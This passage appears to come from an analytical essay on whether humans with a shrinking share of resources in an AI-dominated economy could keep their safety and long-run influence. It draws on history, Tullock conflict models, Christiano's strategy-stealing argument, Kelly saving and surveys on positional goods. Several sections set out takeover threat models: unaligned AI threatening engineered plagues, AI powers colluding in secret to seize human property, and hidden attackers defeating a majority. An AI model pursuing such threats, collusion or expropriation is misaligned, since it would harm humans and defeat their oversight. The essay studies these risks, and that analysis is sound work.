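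Oil-rich states are a useful comparison because their governments can get most of their revenue without their citizens' labour. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

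Eibl and Hertog explain such differences largely by whether rulers feared for their survival. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win support. This suggests that a government that does not need people's labour may still look after them if they could overthrow it. But a government with an army of AI systems might not fear being overthrown. Norway is a more hopeful case. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has used the income for its citizens' benefit.

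### When small parties kept what they had

Trade has sometimes protected a minority long after the original reason for trading disappeared. The economist Saumitra Jha, whose work Salib and Goldstein cite, studied Indian towns that had been ports in the Middle Ages. Muslim merchants there had trading links across the Indian Ocean that their Hindu neighbours could not easily copy or seize. Jha found that between 1850 and 1950, these towns were about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns.

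By then, Muslim merchants had lost their dominance of overseas trade about two centuries earlier. Institutions that grew out of mutual dependence can therefore survive when that dependence weakens. This gives some reason to doubt that humans would lose all protection as soon as AI stopped needing them. But Hindus and Muslims still shared towns and markets, and neither group became vastly more capable than the other.

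In Portugal, on the other hand, being commercially useful did not save wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. According to the historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, the Inquisition targeted these merchants, confiscated their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese partners who might lose everything. The country suffered, but the Inquisition kept the money, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. Trade is a weak protection if the people who can seize a minority's wealth do not suffer from the loss of trade. A single AI company might similarly profit from robbing humans even if AI systems as a whole would lose.

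*Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, examines why white Americans sometimes bought land from Native Americans and sometimes took it by force. Negotiation was common when fighting was expensive. It gave way to more warfare during the nineteenth century, partly because the United States kept a larger permanent army after its war with Mexico in the 1840s, so settlers who wanted land no longer had to do or pay for most of the fighting themselves. The earlier purchases had therefore depended partly on the cost of conflict, as in Powell's model, and were a poor guide to how settlers would behave when that cost fell.

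The Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and they used American law to defend their land. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia resisted the ruling. The federal government could have enforced it, but President Andrew Jackson wanted the Cherokee to leave and did not make Georgia comply. In 1838, the army began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and thousands died.

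Small states have become much safer since the Second World War. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states between two rivals had been especially likely to disappear, but that outright conquest became very rare after 1945. She attributes the decline in conquest largely to a norm against it, which the United States supported. Luxembourg, for example, was occupied by Germany in both world wars but is now a member of NATO and the European Union.

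After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. Kuwait was small, and rich enough to be a tempting target. Unlike the Cherokee, it had help from an outside power that was much stronger than the attacker and had its own reasons to act, including concern about who would control the region's oil.

### What enforcement rests on

Law can make a party's own share matter less by bringing other parties to its defence. In the earlier example of five AI powers with 3,960 units each, suppose that conflict follows Tullock's formula with m at 2. If one power attacks the humans and the other four defend the law, the attacker has only about a 6% chance of winning. If three attack together and the other two defend the law, the attackers' chance is about 68%. Doubling the humans' holdings to 400 units, without reducing anyone else's, would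 lower that chance by only about one percentage point.

The distribution of power among the AI systems may therefore matter much more to humans with a very small share than gaining another 1% themselves. If one power grew to 12,000 units and everyone else together held 8,000, it could break the law alone with about a 69% chance of winning. Even if no power were that large, three systems that could reach a secret agreement would be more dangerous than thousands that could not.

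The other powers also need a reason to defend a party whose defeat would barely strengthen a rival. They might defend it because the same law protects their own property, and letting anyone break that law would put them at risk. A special treaty to protect humans would give them less reason to act, because they could abandon it without weakening the rules they themselves depend on. Humans would be safer if their shares, contracts and land titles were hard to separate from everyone else's.

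Legal protection would depend largely on who ran the courts and the police. If AI systems ran both, humans would need to be able to check that the systems still applied the law impartially, and to replace them if they did not. Humans would also need protection from legal changes, such as the property tax that slowly consumed their 200 units. A constitution could limit such taxes or require human consent to them. But if AI systems controlled enforcement, these safeguards would last only as long as enough of the systems preferred to keep them.

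## Does today's share decide influence over the long-run future?

Even if the law holds and nobody ever takes humans' 200 units, humans would own only 1% of everything, and the owners of the other 99% might decide what most of the future looks like. The parent would not mind much, as long as her children were safe and comfortable. But the philanthropist wants as many happy lives as possible, and most of the lives that will ever exist may lie far in the future.

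Christiano argues that today's decisions have little effect on how many resources the long-run future will contain. The total depends mostly on distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. Faster growth might let people settle space a few decades sooner, but that is trivial when astronomical events take billions of years. He thinks that, apart from causing extinction, people today mainly affect how much weight different values will carry when someone eventually decides how to use the stars.

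If he is right, the philanthropist should not be impressed that human holdings rose from 90 units to 200. Suppose all the resources within reach eventually total a billion units. A 90% share would be 900 million units, and a 1% share 10 million. If today's shares persist until then, she has a strong reason to care about them now, even though her values are purely absolute.

### Why 99% now might mean 99% later

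Christiano thinks that shares might persist because of the strategy-stealing assumption, which he set out in 2019. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to do with it. Money is fairly flexible, but a factory that can make only paperclips is not. Humans need flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

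The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way of winning, because the first player could use it too. An AI can "steal" a strategy by working it out for itself, without spying on a rival. If an unaligned AI can work out how to get rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can do the same and put the money in a human's account.

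Christiano takes the argument about shares from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her games, every player chooses an action, and these actions determine how the players divide a fixed total. The rules are the same for every player, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap payoffs.

Suppose an AI controls one of 100 players and humans control the other 99. If each human player chooses its action in the same way as the AI, but independently of the others, all 100 players can expect the same share. The shares add up to 100%, so the AI can expect 1% and the human players 99% between them.

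The guarantee is weaker when the AI's share doesn't divide evenly into the humans' share. If humans control 60 players and the AI controls 40, humans can form only one group as large as the AI, with 20 players left over. That group and the AI can expect equal shares, so humans are sure of only half the total. A commenter on Taylor's post found that a majority can sometimes get less than its proportional share, so better mathematics could not guarantee every majority a proportional share.

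A minority has no such protection. In another of Taylor's games, the players who choose the most popular action split everything. Suppose 60 of the 100 players secretly agree on one of 1,000 possible actions, picked at random. Each of the other 40 has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the same action, so together they can expect less than 0.1% of the total. Christiano likewise points out that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but a minority can't always copy a majority's. For example, working mainly with people who share your values is more effective when there are more of them.

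Humans could therefore use the symmetry argument to defend their position if they had 99% of resources, but not if they had 1%. In the second case, the AI systems could use it to make sure they kept their 99%, and it would not guarantee humans the remaining 1%.

### When humans can't do what the AI does

Taylor's result also requires that the majority know how its rival chooses its actions, that the total be fixed, and that everybody have the same options. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes how humans might fail to meet these conditions, either because they don't understand the AI's strategy or because they understand it but can't carry it out. For example, a person may know that the Go program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of possible moves, but she can't do this in her head.

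Christiano thinks the most important way the assumption could fail is that people might never learn to build AI systems that are both capable and aligned. If every highly capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else.

Wei Dai, who has written widely about AI alignment, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that even aligned systems might not keep up with unaligned ones. An unaligned AI can plan directly for a goal centuries away, while an AI under human control has to pursue what its users want now, and they may not realise which resources will matter later. Dai compared these users to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may see that the program is getting into better positions, but can't stop this without letting another program choose all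 their moves.

Christiano replied that users could ask their AI to gather whatever is useful for a wide range of goals. If they expected a rival's resources to be more valuable than their own, their AI could start gathering the same kind. This seems right for money and computing power, which everyone knows are useful, but less convincing for a technology that takes decades to develop and whose value only an AI understands. In that case, humans would have to trust their AI's judgement or fall behind.

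#### Threats and fragile bodies

An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that humans live on. Humans' own AI systems could not make the same threat, because the paperclip AI has no body to infect. The plague would make humans' disagreement point much worse without affecting the AI's. Christiano notes that the asymmetry could also favour humans, since machines rely on complex infrastructure that might be easier to disrupt than an ecosystem.

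Aligned AI systems could protect some humans by putting them into storage and reviving them later. Christiano thinks this would work, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary. Protecting people from manipulation could be harder. If an AI does whatever one person wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what that person wants. People could avoid this by talking to hardly anyone, but many would rather accept the risk.

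A party that doesn't mind destruction can make threats even if it has no physical advantage. In Christiano's example, agents with one set of values make up 99% of the world, and the other 1% threaten to destroy it unless they get half. The majority can't answer with the same threat, because it wants the world to survive.

How much the majority should concede depends on how seriously it takes the threat and on what it values. Suppose it holds 99 of 100 units and would keep 50 if it gave in. A majority with the philanthropist's values should give in only if it thinks refusing carries more than about a 49% chance of losing everything, while one as easily satisfied as the parent should give in even if it thinks the chance is only 3%. Satiable values therefore make a party much easier to blackmail. Either kind of majority might do better to refuse if giving in would invite another threat.

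In a game devised by a critic of the assumption, a cautious party can lose everything without anyone carrying out a threat. A and B compete for a prize that only one of them can win, and winning is worth 3 to each. If B wins, A still gets 2, but if A wins, B gets nothing. If both lose, neither gets anything.

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, with the 60% chance in its favour. If B also passes, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 3, so B would rather press, which is worth 1.8, than pass, which is worth 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

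The two players have the same powers, and A has the advantage of going first, but B gets the whole prize because A cares more about avoiding a disaster. Humans who would rather live under an AI they dislike than risk extinction could be in A's position, whatever their share of resources.

#### Recklessness and teamwork

Reckless actors can also use risky strategies that others would avoid, such as developing a dangerous technology without testing it first. Christiano doesn't think this matters much now, because causing extinction by accident seems much harder than causing it on purpose. He adds that this depends on current technology and could change.

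AI systems may also be better than humans at working together. If their values are easy to write down, they could agree on an exact compromise between those values and pursue it together, while humans quarrel over how to govern a joint project. Christiano expects the effect to be limited. If better teamwork made the AI systems' resources 20% more effective, AI systems with 1% of all resources would have about as much influence as if they had 1.2%. But if the advantage made their resources grow faster, even a small advantage could eventually matter a great deal.

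### Spending now and growing later

Humans could lose influence without any conflict by enjoying their wealth. Christiano imagines that humans hold 99% of all resources and devote a tenth of them to influencing the future, while an AI holds 1% and devotes all of it. Humans then commit 9.9% of all resources and the AI commits 1%, so the AI has about 9% of the influence. If the AI started with 10% and both sides devoted the same fractions as before, it would have more than half.

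Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. Once humans have set aside 9.9 units for the future, those units can grow as fast as the AI's, so the AI's share need not keep rising. He adds that a majority might recover some of the loss, for example by taxing savers. Dai found this too glib, because people might decide after careful reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term. By then, even a one-time loss could mean they had lost much of the universe's potential value.

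The loss is much larger if human holdings keep growing more slowly. Suppose humans start with 99 units and the AI with 1, and human holdings grow by 2% a year while the AI's grow by 5%. The AI's holdings rise relative to humans' by a factor of 1.05/1.02 each year, so the two are equal after t years, where

(1.05 / 1.02)^t = 99

Suppose humans start with 99% of all resources and an AI with 1%, and human holdings grow by 2% a year while the AI's grow by 5%. The AI would draw level after about 158 years, when humans would be 23 times richer than at the start. After about another 158 years, humans would be more than 500 times richer than at the start but hold only 1% of the total. If human holdings grew by 4% a year instead of 2%, the AI would take about 480 years to draw level. If human holdings grew by 20% a year and the AI's by 50%, it would take about 21 years.

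Growth can't continue at these rates forever. If growth in the original example stopped after about 197 years, when the total reached 20,000 units, humans would still have about a quarter. With secure property, that division might then last for a very long time. The final shares therefore depend on how long rapid growth lasts and how much faster the AI grows.

#### Who would own the future if machines did all the work?

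A difference in saving alone can produce such a gap. Suppose every investor earns 10% a year. If AI systems reinvest all of it and humans spend half, AI holdings grow by 10% a year and human holdings by 5%. AI systems that start with 1% of the total would hold as much as humans after about 99 years.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that saving will matter much more once AI and robots can do all work. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little to a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulated more equipment, each piece earned less and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, returns no longer fall for this reason, and owners can keep reinvesting without running out of workers.

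*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an economist's reply, stresses that the argument depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Most estimates put this well below the level needed for a spiral of rising inequality. Trammell and Patel accept these estimates as a description of the past and cite a review of 77 studies that supports them. The dispute is therefore about how complete automation will become, which data from economies that still needed workers can't settle.

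Some evidence suggests that saving affects shares even in such economies. Lieberknecht and Vermeulen (2022), in *Wealth and income inequality in the long run*, found that the richest people's shares of wealth and income moved together over the past century in France and the United States. In their model, how much the rich save relative to everyone else determines this relationship.

Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, the world will belong increasingly to those who start out richest, save the most, invest for long-run growth and commit to keep saving and investing this way. Investing for long-run growth requires some caution. Suppose a venture has an even chance each year of tripling the money put into it or losing all of it. Someone who stakes everything every year increases her wealth by 50% a year on average, but she has less than a one in 1,000 chance of having anything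 left after ten years. Someone who stakes a quarter of her wealth each year typically grows about 6% richer a year and never goes broke.

The quarter comes from the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who follow something close to this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. If the philanthropist staked everything each year, she would maximise her expected wealth but almost certainly end up with no influence.

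Trammell and Patel write mainly about competition among human owners. Humans have the advantage of owning everything now, but an AI system with its own resources might meet most of Trammell and Patel's conditions better than a person. It would not need to pay for food, holidays or retirement, and they note that AI systems may find it much easier to commit to a policy.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* points out that their conclusion assumes, without stating it, that humans will remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly in a world of minds far better than theirs, and live under laws that protect private property indefinitely and at any scale. A commenter on the original essay argues that AI systems will end up owning most capital, for the reasons Millidge gives. If so, the essay may be a better guide to which kinds of owner will win than to whether those owners will be human.

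A majority of humans could try to stop the process with taxes. In the example with growth of 2% and 5%, an annual tax of about 2.9% on the AI's holdings would keep its share at 1%. Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on large fortunes and consider requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year. American foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if interest rates were many times higher.

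Such taxes would need international agreement, because owners can put new investment wherever taxes are lowest. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and she reinvests all her returns in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, her holdings in the low-tax country will be twice those in the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year. A country that attracted most of the world's capital could soon outgrow the rest combined, and might then be strong enough to ignore their demands. A majority that wants to tax a fast-growing minority therefore has good reason to start early.

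### Values that care only about expansion

Some values might have an advantage in competition even if alignment were solved and everyone saved at the same rate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He distinguishes it from ordinary waste, such as an arms race. Both sides would gain by ending an arms race, so better ways of making agreements might help. Agreement is much harder with a rival that wants the thing that makes the competition wasteful.

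His main example is "locust-like" values, his term for wanting only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants happy lives and an AI that wants paperclips both need resources left over at the end, so they could agree not to waste them in a race. An AI with locust-like values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and it would have no reason to agree to stop because it values the consumption itself.

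A model from the debate over strategy-stealing shows how much competition could waste. Two parties each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each can burn any part of what it has to win a larger share, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what each burns, as in Tullock's formula with m at 1. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and wins half of the new one. That leaves each with three-quarters of a galaxy, compared with a whole one if they had agreed to share peacefully.

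Now suppose one party cares only about capturing the second galaxy, so it burns its entire half of the first. The other does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with about 0.59 of a galaxy in total. The two began with equal shares and the same options, but the one that put no value on what it burned won 71% of the second galaxy. Total resources also shrank in both cases, which Taylor's symmetry argument does not allow.

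Carlsmith also gives more familiar examples: a ruthless AI might lie and steal while its rival keeps its promises, or save time by never asking whether its goals are worth pursuing. Dai raised a related case, in which the most effective strategy involves creating minds that suffer. Humans could copy that strategy, but doing so might defeat the purpose of winning. In the discussion after his talk, Carlsmith conceded that it is a little unfair to search all possible values for some that would beat good values, since people may never build an AI that has them.

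It is also unclear how much influence an expander could gain by burning resources to travel faster. If it travelled 1% faster than its rivals, it could start ten years later, overtake them after about 1,000 years, and reach everything beyond that point first. But spacecraft might get close to the speed of light using only a small fraction of a galaxy's resources, in which case burning the rest would gain almost nothing.

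Whoever arrived first might also be able to hold what it had claimed, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances while defenders could prepare in place. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and so expected the future to lose about 20% of its value if locust-like values were left completely unchecked. The same commenter admits that the most efficient structures might be easy targets, because they would be too large to dodge. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about war in space.

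A future full of expanders might not be worthless. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether such minds would be conscious. But he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, so he does not want to take the risk.

### Can the majority simply say no?

Humans with 99% of all resources could stop an AI with 1% from carrying out its plans, as a government does with a criminal gang, without having to match its every strategy. Christiano makes this point himself, and it is partly why he considers strategy-stealing a good enough approximation to start from, though he concedes that it "isn't really true". Some readers thought that his own list of exceptions showed the assumption to be mostly false.

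A majority can restrain a minority only if it knows the minority exists and acts first. One commenter argued that, with current technology, a hidden group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources could have a good chance of destroying everyone else in a surprise attack. This is only a guess, but it shows why a lead of 99 to 1 might not keep the majority safe if attack is much easier than defence.

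Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, also doubts that people with well-behaved AI systems could always stop a few bad ones. Attackers may have an advantage, and people might not trust their own systems enough to give them the power they needed. Byrnes suggests that the only workable defences may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building dangerous AI, or relying on friendly systems that humans can no longer correct, which would be much like letting the AI make all the decisions.

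Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least to restrain locust-like values. But whoever enforced those limits might have to control who could settle space, build weapons or create new kinds of minds. Such an authority could become a tyranny or lock in the world's values before people had worked out what they wanted. Humans might then lose the freedom to decide later how to use their resources, even if they kept 99% of the total.

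## How does this case differ from valuing relative standing for its own sake?

So far, we have discussed a larger share only as a means to other things, such as better terms, safety or a say in what happens to the stars. But some people want to be ahead, or at least not far behind, for its own sake. The two attitudes are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choices.

Let y be the amount a person holds now, s her share, and z the amount she will eventually have or achieve. On the instrumental view, the value of her position is

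V = E[u(z) | y, s]

This is the average value to her of the amount she ends up with, given what she holds and what share it is. Share matters only because it changes how likely each final amount is. On the intrinsic view, share also has value of its own:

W = E[u(z) | y, s] + λs

Here λ is the weight she puts on share itself. If λ is zero, the two formulas are the same. To tell the views apart, we have to change her share while keeping the probability of each final amount fixed.

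In the running example, human holdings rise from 90 units to 200 while the human share falls from 90% to 1%. Suppose both positions are completely secure and a person values every unit equally. On the instrumental view, she should accept the change. On the intrinsic view, she should weigh the 110 units gained against the 89 percentage points lost, and refuse if each point is worth more than about 1.24 units to her.

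A formula that includes relative standing doesn't show why a person cares about it. Grieco's formula seems to describe an intrinsic concern, but he gave an instrumental reason for it, that a friend may become an enemy.

### Positional goods and status

The economist Fred Hirsch popularised the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He wrote about things that economic growth can't provide for everyone, such as a house in an unspoilt place or a job at the top of an organisation. He compared people competing for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define a positional good as one whose absolute value to its owner depends on her place in the distribution of that good (Brighouse, *More on Positional Goods*, 2004).

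Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs and employers choose the applicants with the most education. A bachelor's degree becomes less useful if the other applicants get doctorates. An applicant may mind this even if she only wants the salary and doesn't care about being better educated than anyone else. Standing can therefore matter to someone with absolute values, so wanting a positional good like the degree is not evidence of valuing relative standing for its own sake.

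The economist Robert Frank (2005) gives an evolutionary reason to expect people to care about standing itself. Early human societies often had famines, but there was always some food, and those with relatively more resources got fed. People who cared most about their relative holdings would have worked hardest to increase them, so they would have been more likely to survive. The desire for rank would have evolved because rank was useful, but their descendants might want it for its own sake, even when they have plenty to eat.

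Evolution probably did not settle what counts as high rank, though. The economist Andrew Postlewaite (1997) points out in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* that people may be innately sensitive to strength or intelligence, but hardly to university degrees. He expects the link between degrees and status to vary between societies. The link between status and a share of the world's computing power would presumably vary too.

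#### What people choose in surveys

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health that tried to measure how common concern for relative standing is. Respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half preferred the smaller income that put them ahead.

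The answers depend on the amounts and on the good. In one set of results from Solnick and Hemenway's surveys, 33% chose the positional world with the figures above, and 48% did when every figure was four times as large. The 1998 survey, as quoted in Robin Hanson's *Mea Culpa*, found that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least positional. Solnick and Hemenway's *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005) found that health and safety were also among the least positional.

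In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) put a similar question to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents could choose to earn €3,000 a month after tax while others earned €2,000, choose to earn €4,000 while others earned €6,000, or say they had no preference. About 33% chose the lower income with higher standing. Only 16% made the corresponding choice about debt, and 25% made it about leisure. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the better relative position than the better absolute outcome.

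People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the positional world for every item except debt. This link mostly held when Behringer and colleagues controlled for other possible motives, such as feeling short of money or worrying about the environmental effects of growth. In a separate experiment, Obst (2025) found that people whom the 1998 method classed as positional also reacted more strongly to social comparison. The surveys therefore seem to measure a real concern with relative standing.

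But these survey results don't show that people value standing for its own sake. A parent may want her child to be cleverer than other children because universities and employers choose the cleverest applicants. Telling respondents that prices are the same removes one practical reason for wanting to be ahead, but it doesn't remove the competition for university places and jobs. Nobody has to compete to enjoy a day off, which could explain why vacation time looked less positional. However, *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* found that relative standing matters even for vacations and insurance, and that absolute amounts matter even for cars and houses.

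### Five cases that separate the two views

Suppose again that humans hold 200 of 20,000 units and AI systems hold the rest. The table lists the advice that follows from each view in five variations of this case.

| Situation | Instrumental view | Intrinsic view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' position is perfectly secure | Give up nothing for a larger share | Give up some units for a larger share |
| A disaster destroys most of a rival's resources | Welcome it only if the rival was dangerous or an obstacle | Welcome it in one respect, even if the rival was harmless |
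| A trusted ally holds everything else | Don't mind, and perhaps prefer a richer ally | Mind being far behind |
| Humans already have enough to deter an attack | Avoid falling below that level, with less reason to rise above it | Want more at every level |
| The rival can't use its wealth for force | Worry only about other kinds of leverage | Mind as much as before |

A perfect guarantee has to cover more than property. If it protects only the 200 units, the parent should be content, because her children will be safe, but the philanthropist may still worry that the owners of the other 19,800 units will claim most of the stars. She stops having a reason to want a larger share only if the guarantee also covers everything her units might have achieved in the long run. Even then, someone who values relative standing for its own sake should want to move up.

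Suppose a disaster leaves the AI systems with 1,980 units. The human share rises from 1% to about 9%, although humans have gained no resources. If the two sides would otherwise fight for everything and the decisiveness exponent, m, is 2, humans' chance of winning rises from about 0.01% to 1%. Their average winnings from a fight rise from 2 units to 22, so anyone with absolute values should be relieved. If m is 1, their average winnings are 200 units with or without the disaster. The philanthropist then gains nothing, but the parent is safer because her chance of winning rises from 1% to about 9%. If the AI systems had been peaceful trading partners, both the philanthropist and the parent should regret the disaster.

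Valuing relative standing instrumentally can be less peaceful than valuing it for its own sake. Someone who fears a rival may want the rival's resources destroyed much more than someone who merely wants to be ahead does. But trying to destroy them could start the war that the first person fears.

With an ally, much depends on what humans need to trust it to do. The parent needs it to leave her children alone and perhaps defend them, while the philanthropist needs it to want happy lives as much as she does. If it does, the philanthropist may not care who owns the units. But if humans value relative standing for its own sake, being far behind still matters to them however kind the ally is, unless they count its success as their own, as a mother might when her daughter earns more than she does.

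Trust also has to last. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) argues that unequal gains are less dangerous in a world of many powers, partly because alliances shift so often that a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cooperating less. But if alliances shift that often, relying on one ally forever is also risky.

Deterrence creates a threshold. Suppose humans need 5% of all resources to deter an attack and hold 8%. For the parent, rising to 12% adds little except a margin for error, but if the share falls to 4%, she could lose everything. In the simple formula for the intrinsic view, the value of standing itself changes by the same amount in both cases. But a minimum deterrent does not give humans a vote on how to divide space, so the philanthropist may have reason to want more than 5%.

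If AI systems can't turn their wealth into force, Powell's result gives a person with absolute values one less reason to mind their gains. The AI systems might still outbid humans for land, pay for political campaigns or withhold something humans need. If they can't do those things either, she should be indifferent to their wealth. Someone who values standing might still mind it, and might mind a rival's palaces more than an army she never sees.

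### Why behaviour may not reveal the motive

*Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1992) showed how a concern for rank can arise among people who want only ordinary goods. Markets do not allocate everything people want, and if status decides who gets the rest, people have reason to seek status. The paper's main example is marriage.

Suppose two men have savings of 19 and 20 units, and two women have 10 and 30. Couples share what they have, and the richer man marries the richer woman. The household of the man with 19 units will have 29, and his rival's will have 50. If he saves 2 more units, he overtakes his rival and his household has 51. If his rival loses 2 units instead, his household has 49. He therefore has a reason to work harder than his rival and to be pleased when his rival loses money, even though all he wants is to consume more. If both men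 save 2 more units, their ranks stay the same.

A different custom can make this concern disappear. In another version of the model, men inherit their rank, and the highest-ranked men marry the richest women whether or not they are rich themselves. A woman might prefer a richer man of low rank, but if she married him, her sons would lose their rank and make worse marriages. Postlewaite reports that in some economies this threat is enough to keep the custom going. Families then save less, even though their underlying desires are the same, because more wealth no longer improves a son's rank. If they had valued being richer than their neighbours for its own sake, they would still have had that reason to save.

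Postlewaite calls the underlying desires "deep" preferences, and the apparent desire for rank a "reduced-form" preference. He compares the reduced-form preference to a taste for hamburgers. An economist can predict how many hamburgers people will buy at a new price without knowing what happens in their brains, but can't reliably predict from that taste how they would feel after eating hamburgers three times a day for a year. Similarly, a change in tax law could alter how much people care about rank by changing the distribution of wealth.

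Measuring λ raises the same problem. If we estimate it from what people do while a strong rival could rob them, the estimate will include their fear of being robbed. Adding a separate allowance for danger would then count that fear twice, and using the same estimate after the danger had passed would overstate how competitive people are.

Motives can also change between generations. Postlewaite suggests that parents who care only about how much their children consume might teach them to want to be richer than others, for fear that they would otherwise choose too much leisure. The children would then value rank directly, although their parents did not. Unlike an evolved desire, this one could change within a generation. Humans who worry about their share for good practical reasons might likewise raise children who want a large share even when they no longer need it.

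#### Evidence that partly separates the motives

*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) tests the motives by separating being rich from looking rich. It gave 4,934 Americans choices that varied their own income, the country's average income and what other people thought they earned. On average, people would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the country's average income by 1%, and 0.259% to make others think they earned 1% more.

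Lower average income also makes a person look richer by comparison, which could account for all of the first effect. Bottan and colleagues estimate that knowing one is richer than others matters at most 19.3% as much as having others believe it, and perhaps not at all. People who look rich may get better treatment, so even this concern for reputation could be partly instrumental. Some participants would have paid to raise other people's incomes, perhaps because richer neighbours can support better public services.

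These results come from hypothetical choices in a paper that had not been peer-reviewed. In the main version, participants earned a bonus for predicting what most people would choose, so the results reflect participants' own preferences only if they projected those preferences onto others. When asked what they would choose themselves, participants on average preferred others to think them poorer. Bottan and colleagues think participants were reluctant to seem vain.

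Evidence on where people choose to live is mixed, and it doesn't isolate concern for relative standing, because a richer neighbourhood also tends to have better schools and higher rents. *People barely care about relative income* argues that hardly anyone moves to a poorer place to feel rich and that moving to a richer neighbourhood is far more common, but Bottan and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to relocate to areas with lower average income.

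Another test is whether it matters who the rival is. In experiments reported in *Motivations for Choice* (2002), the political scientist David Rousseau found that people's concern for relative gains varied with the nature of the opponent, the context and their own beliefs. This suggests that the concern is partly instrumental, because people who simply wanted to be ahead of everybody would not care who the opponent was. The test is not conclusive, though, since a football fan may want their team to finish above one particular club without being afraid of it.

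Some of Rousseau's subjects aimed for equal outcomes instead of an advantage. Others sought relative gains when there was something to win and absolute gains when there was something to lose. Fear of a stronger rival does not easily explain that second pattern, because losing 10 units while a rival loses none can be just as dangerous as gaining none while the rival gains 10. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, by Yeung and Quek, reports a later survey experiment conducted during the trade war between China and the United States. It found that when both countries gained from trade, people wanted their own to gain more, which could reflect either fear of a stronger rival or valuing relative standing for its own sake.

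The motives may be easier to tell apart when someone offers a deal. A person who wants a larger share only for safety should accept a smaller one in return for a guarantee of safety that she trusts. A person who wants to be on top may refuse, because no guarantee makes up for being second. Yin (2017) argues that bargaining weakens a hierarchy, so people trying to establish or preserve one suffer a social loss when they bargain. In Yin's model, such people refuse to bargain even when this loss is small compared with the possible gains, because their opponent cannot make a credible commitment. But refusal doesn't prove that a person wants status, since she may not believe the guarantee.

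### Levelling down, envy and reliable protection

Critics of the intrinsic view can point to the disaster that left AI systems with 1,980 units. If those systems were harmless, nobody became richer or safer, yet the intrinsic view implies that something improved. Egalitarianism faces a corresponding complaint, called the levelling-down objection, that it is absurd to think a change is in any way for the better if it only makes the better-off worse off. In *Equality and Priority* (1997), Derek Parfit compared egalitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. As *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (2008) explains, he argued that prioritarianism avoids the objection.

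Valuing one's own standing differs from valuing equality. An egalitarian and a person who wants to be ahead may both want AI systems to have less when humans hold 1% of resources. If humans held 60%, the egalitarian would want humans to have less, while the other person would still want them to have more. She can't defend that wish by appealing to equality, which makes it harder to justify to others.

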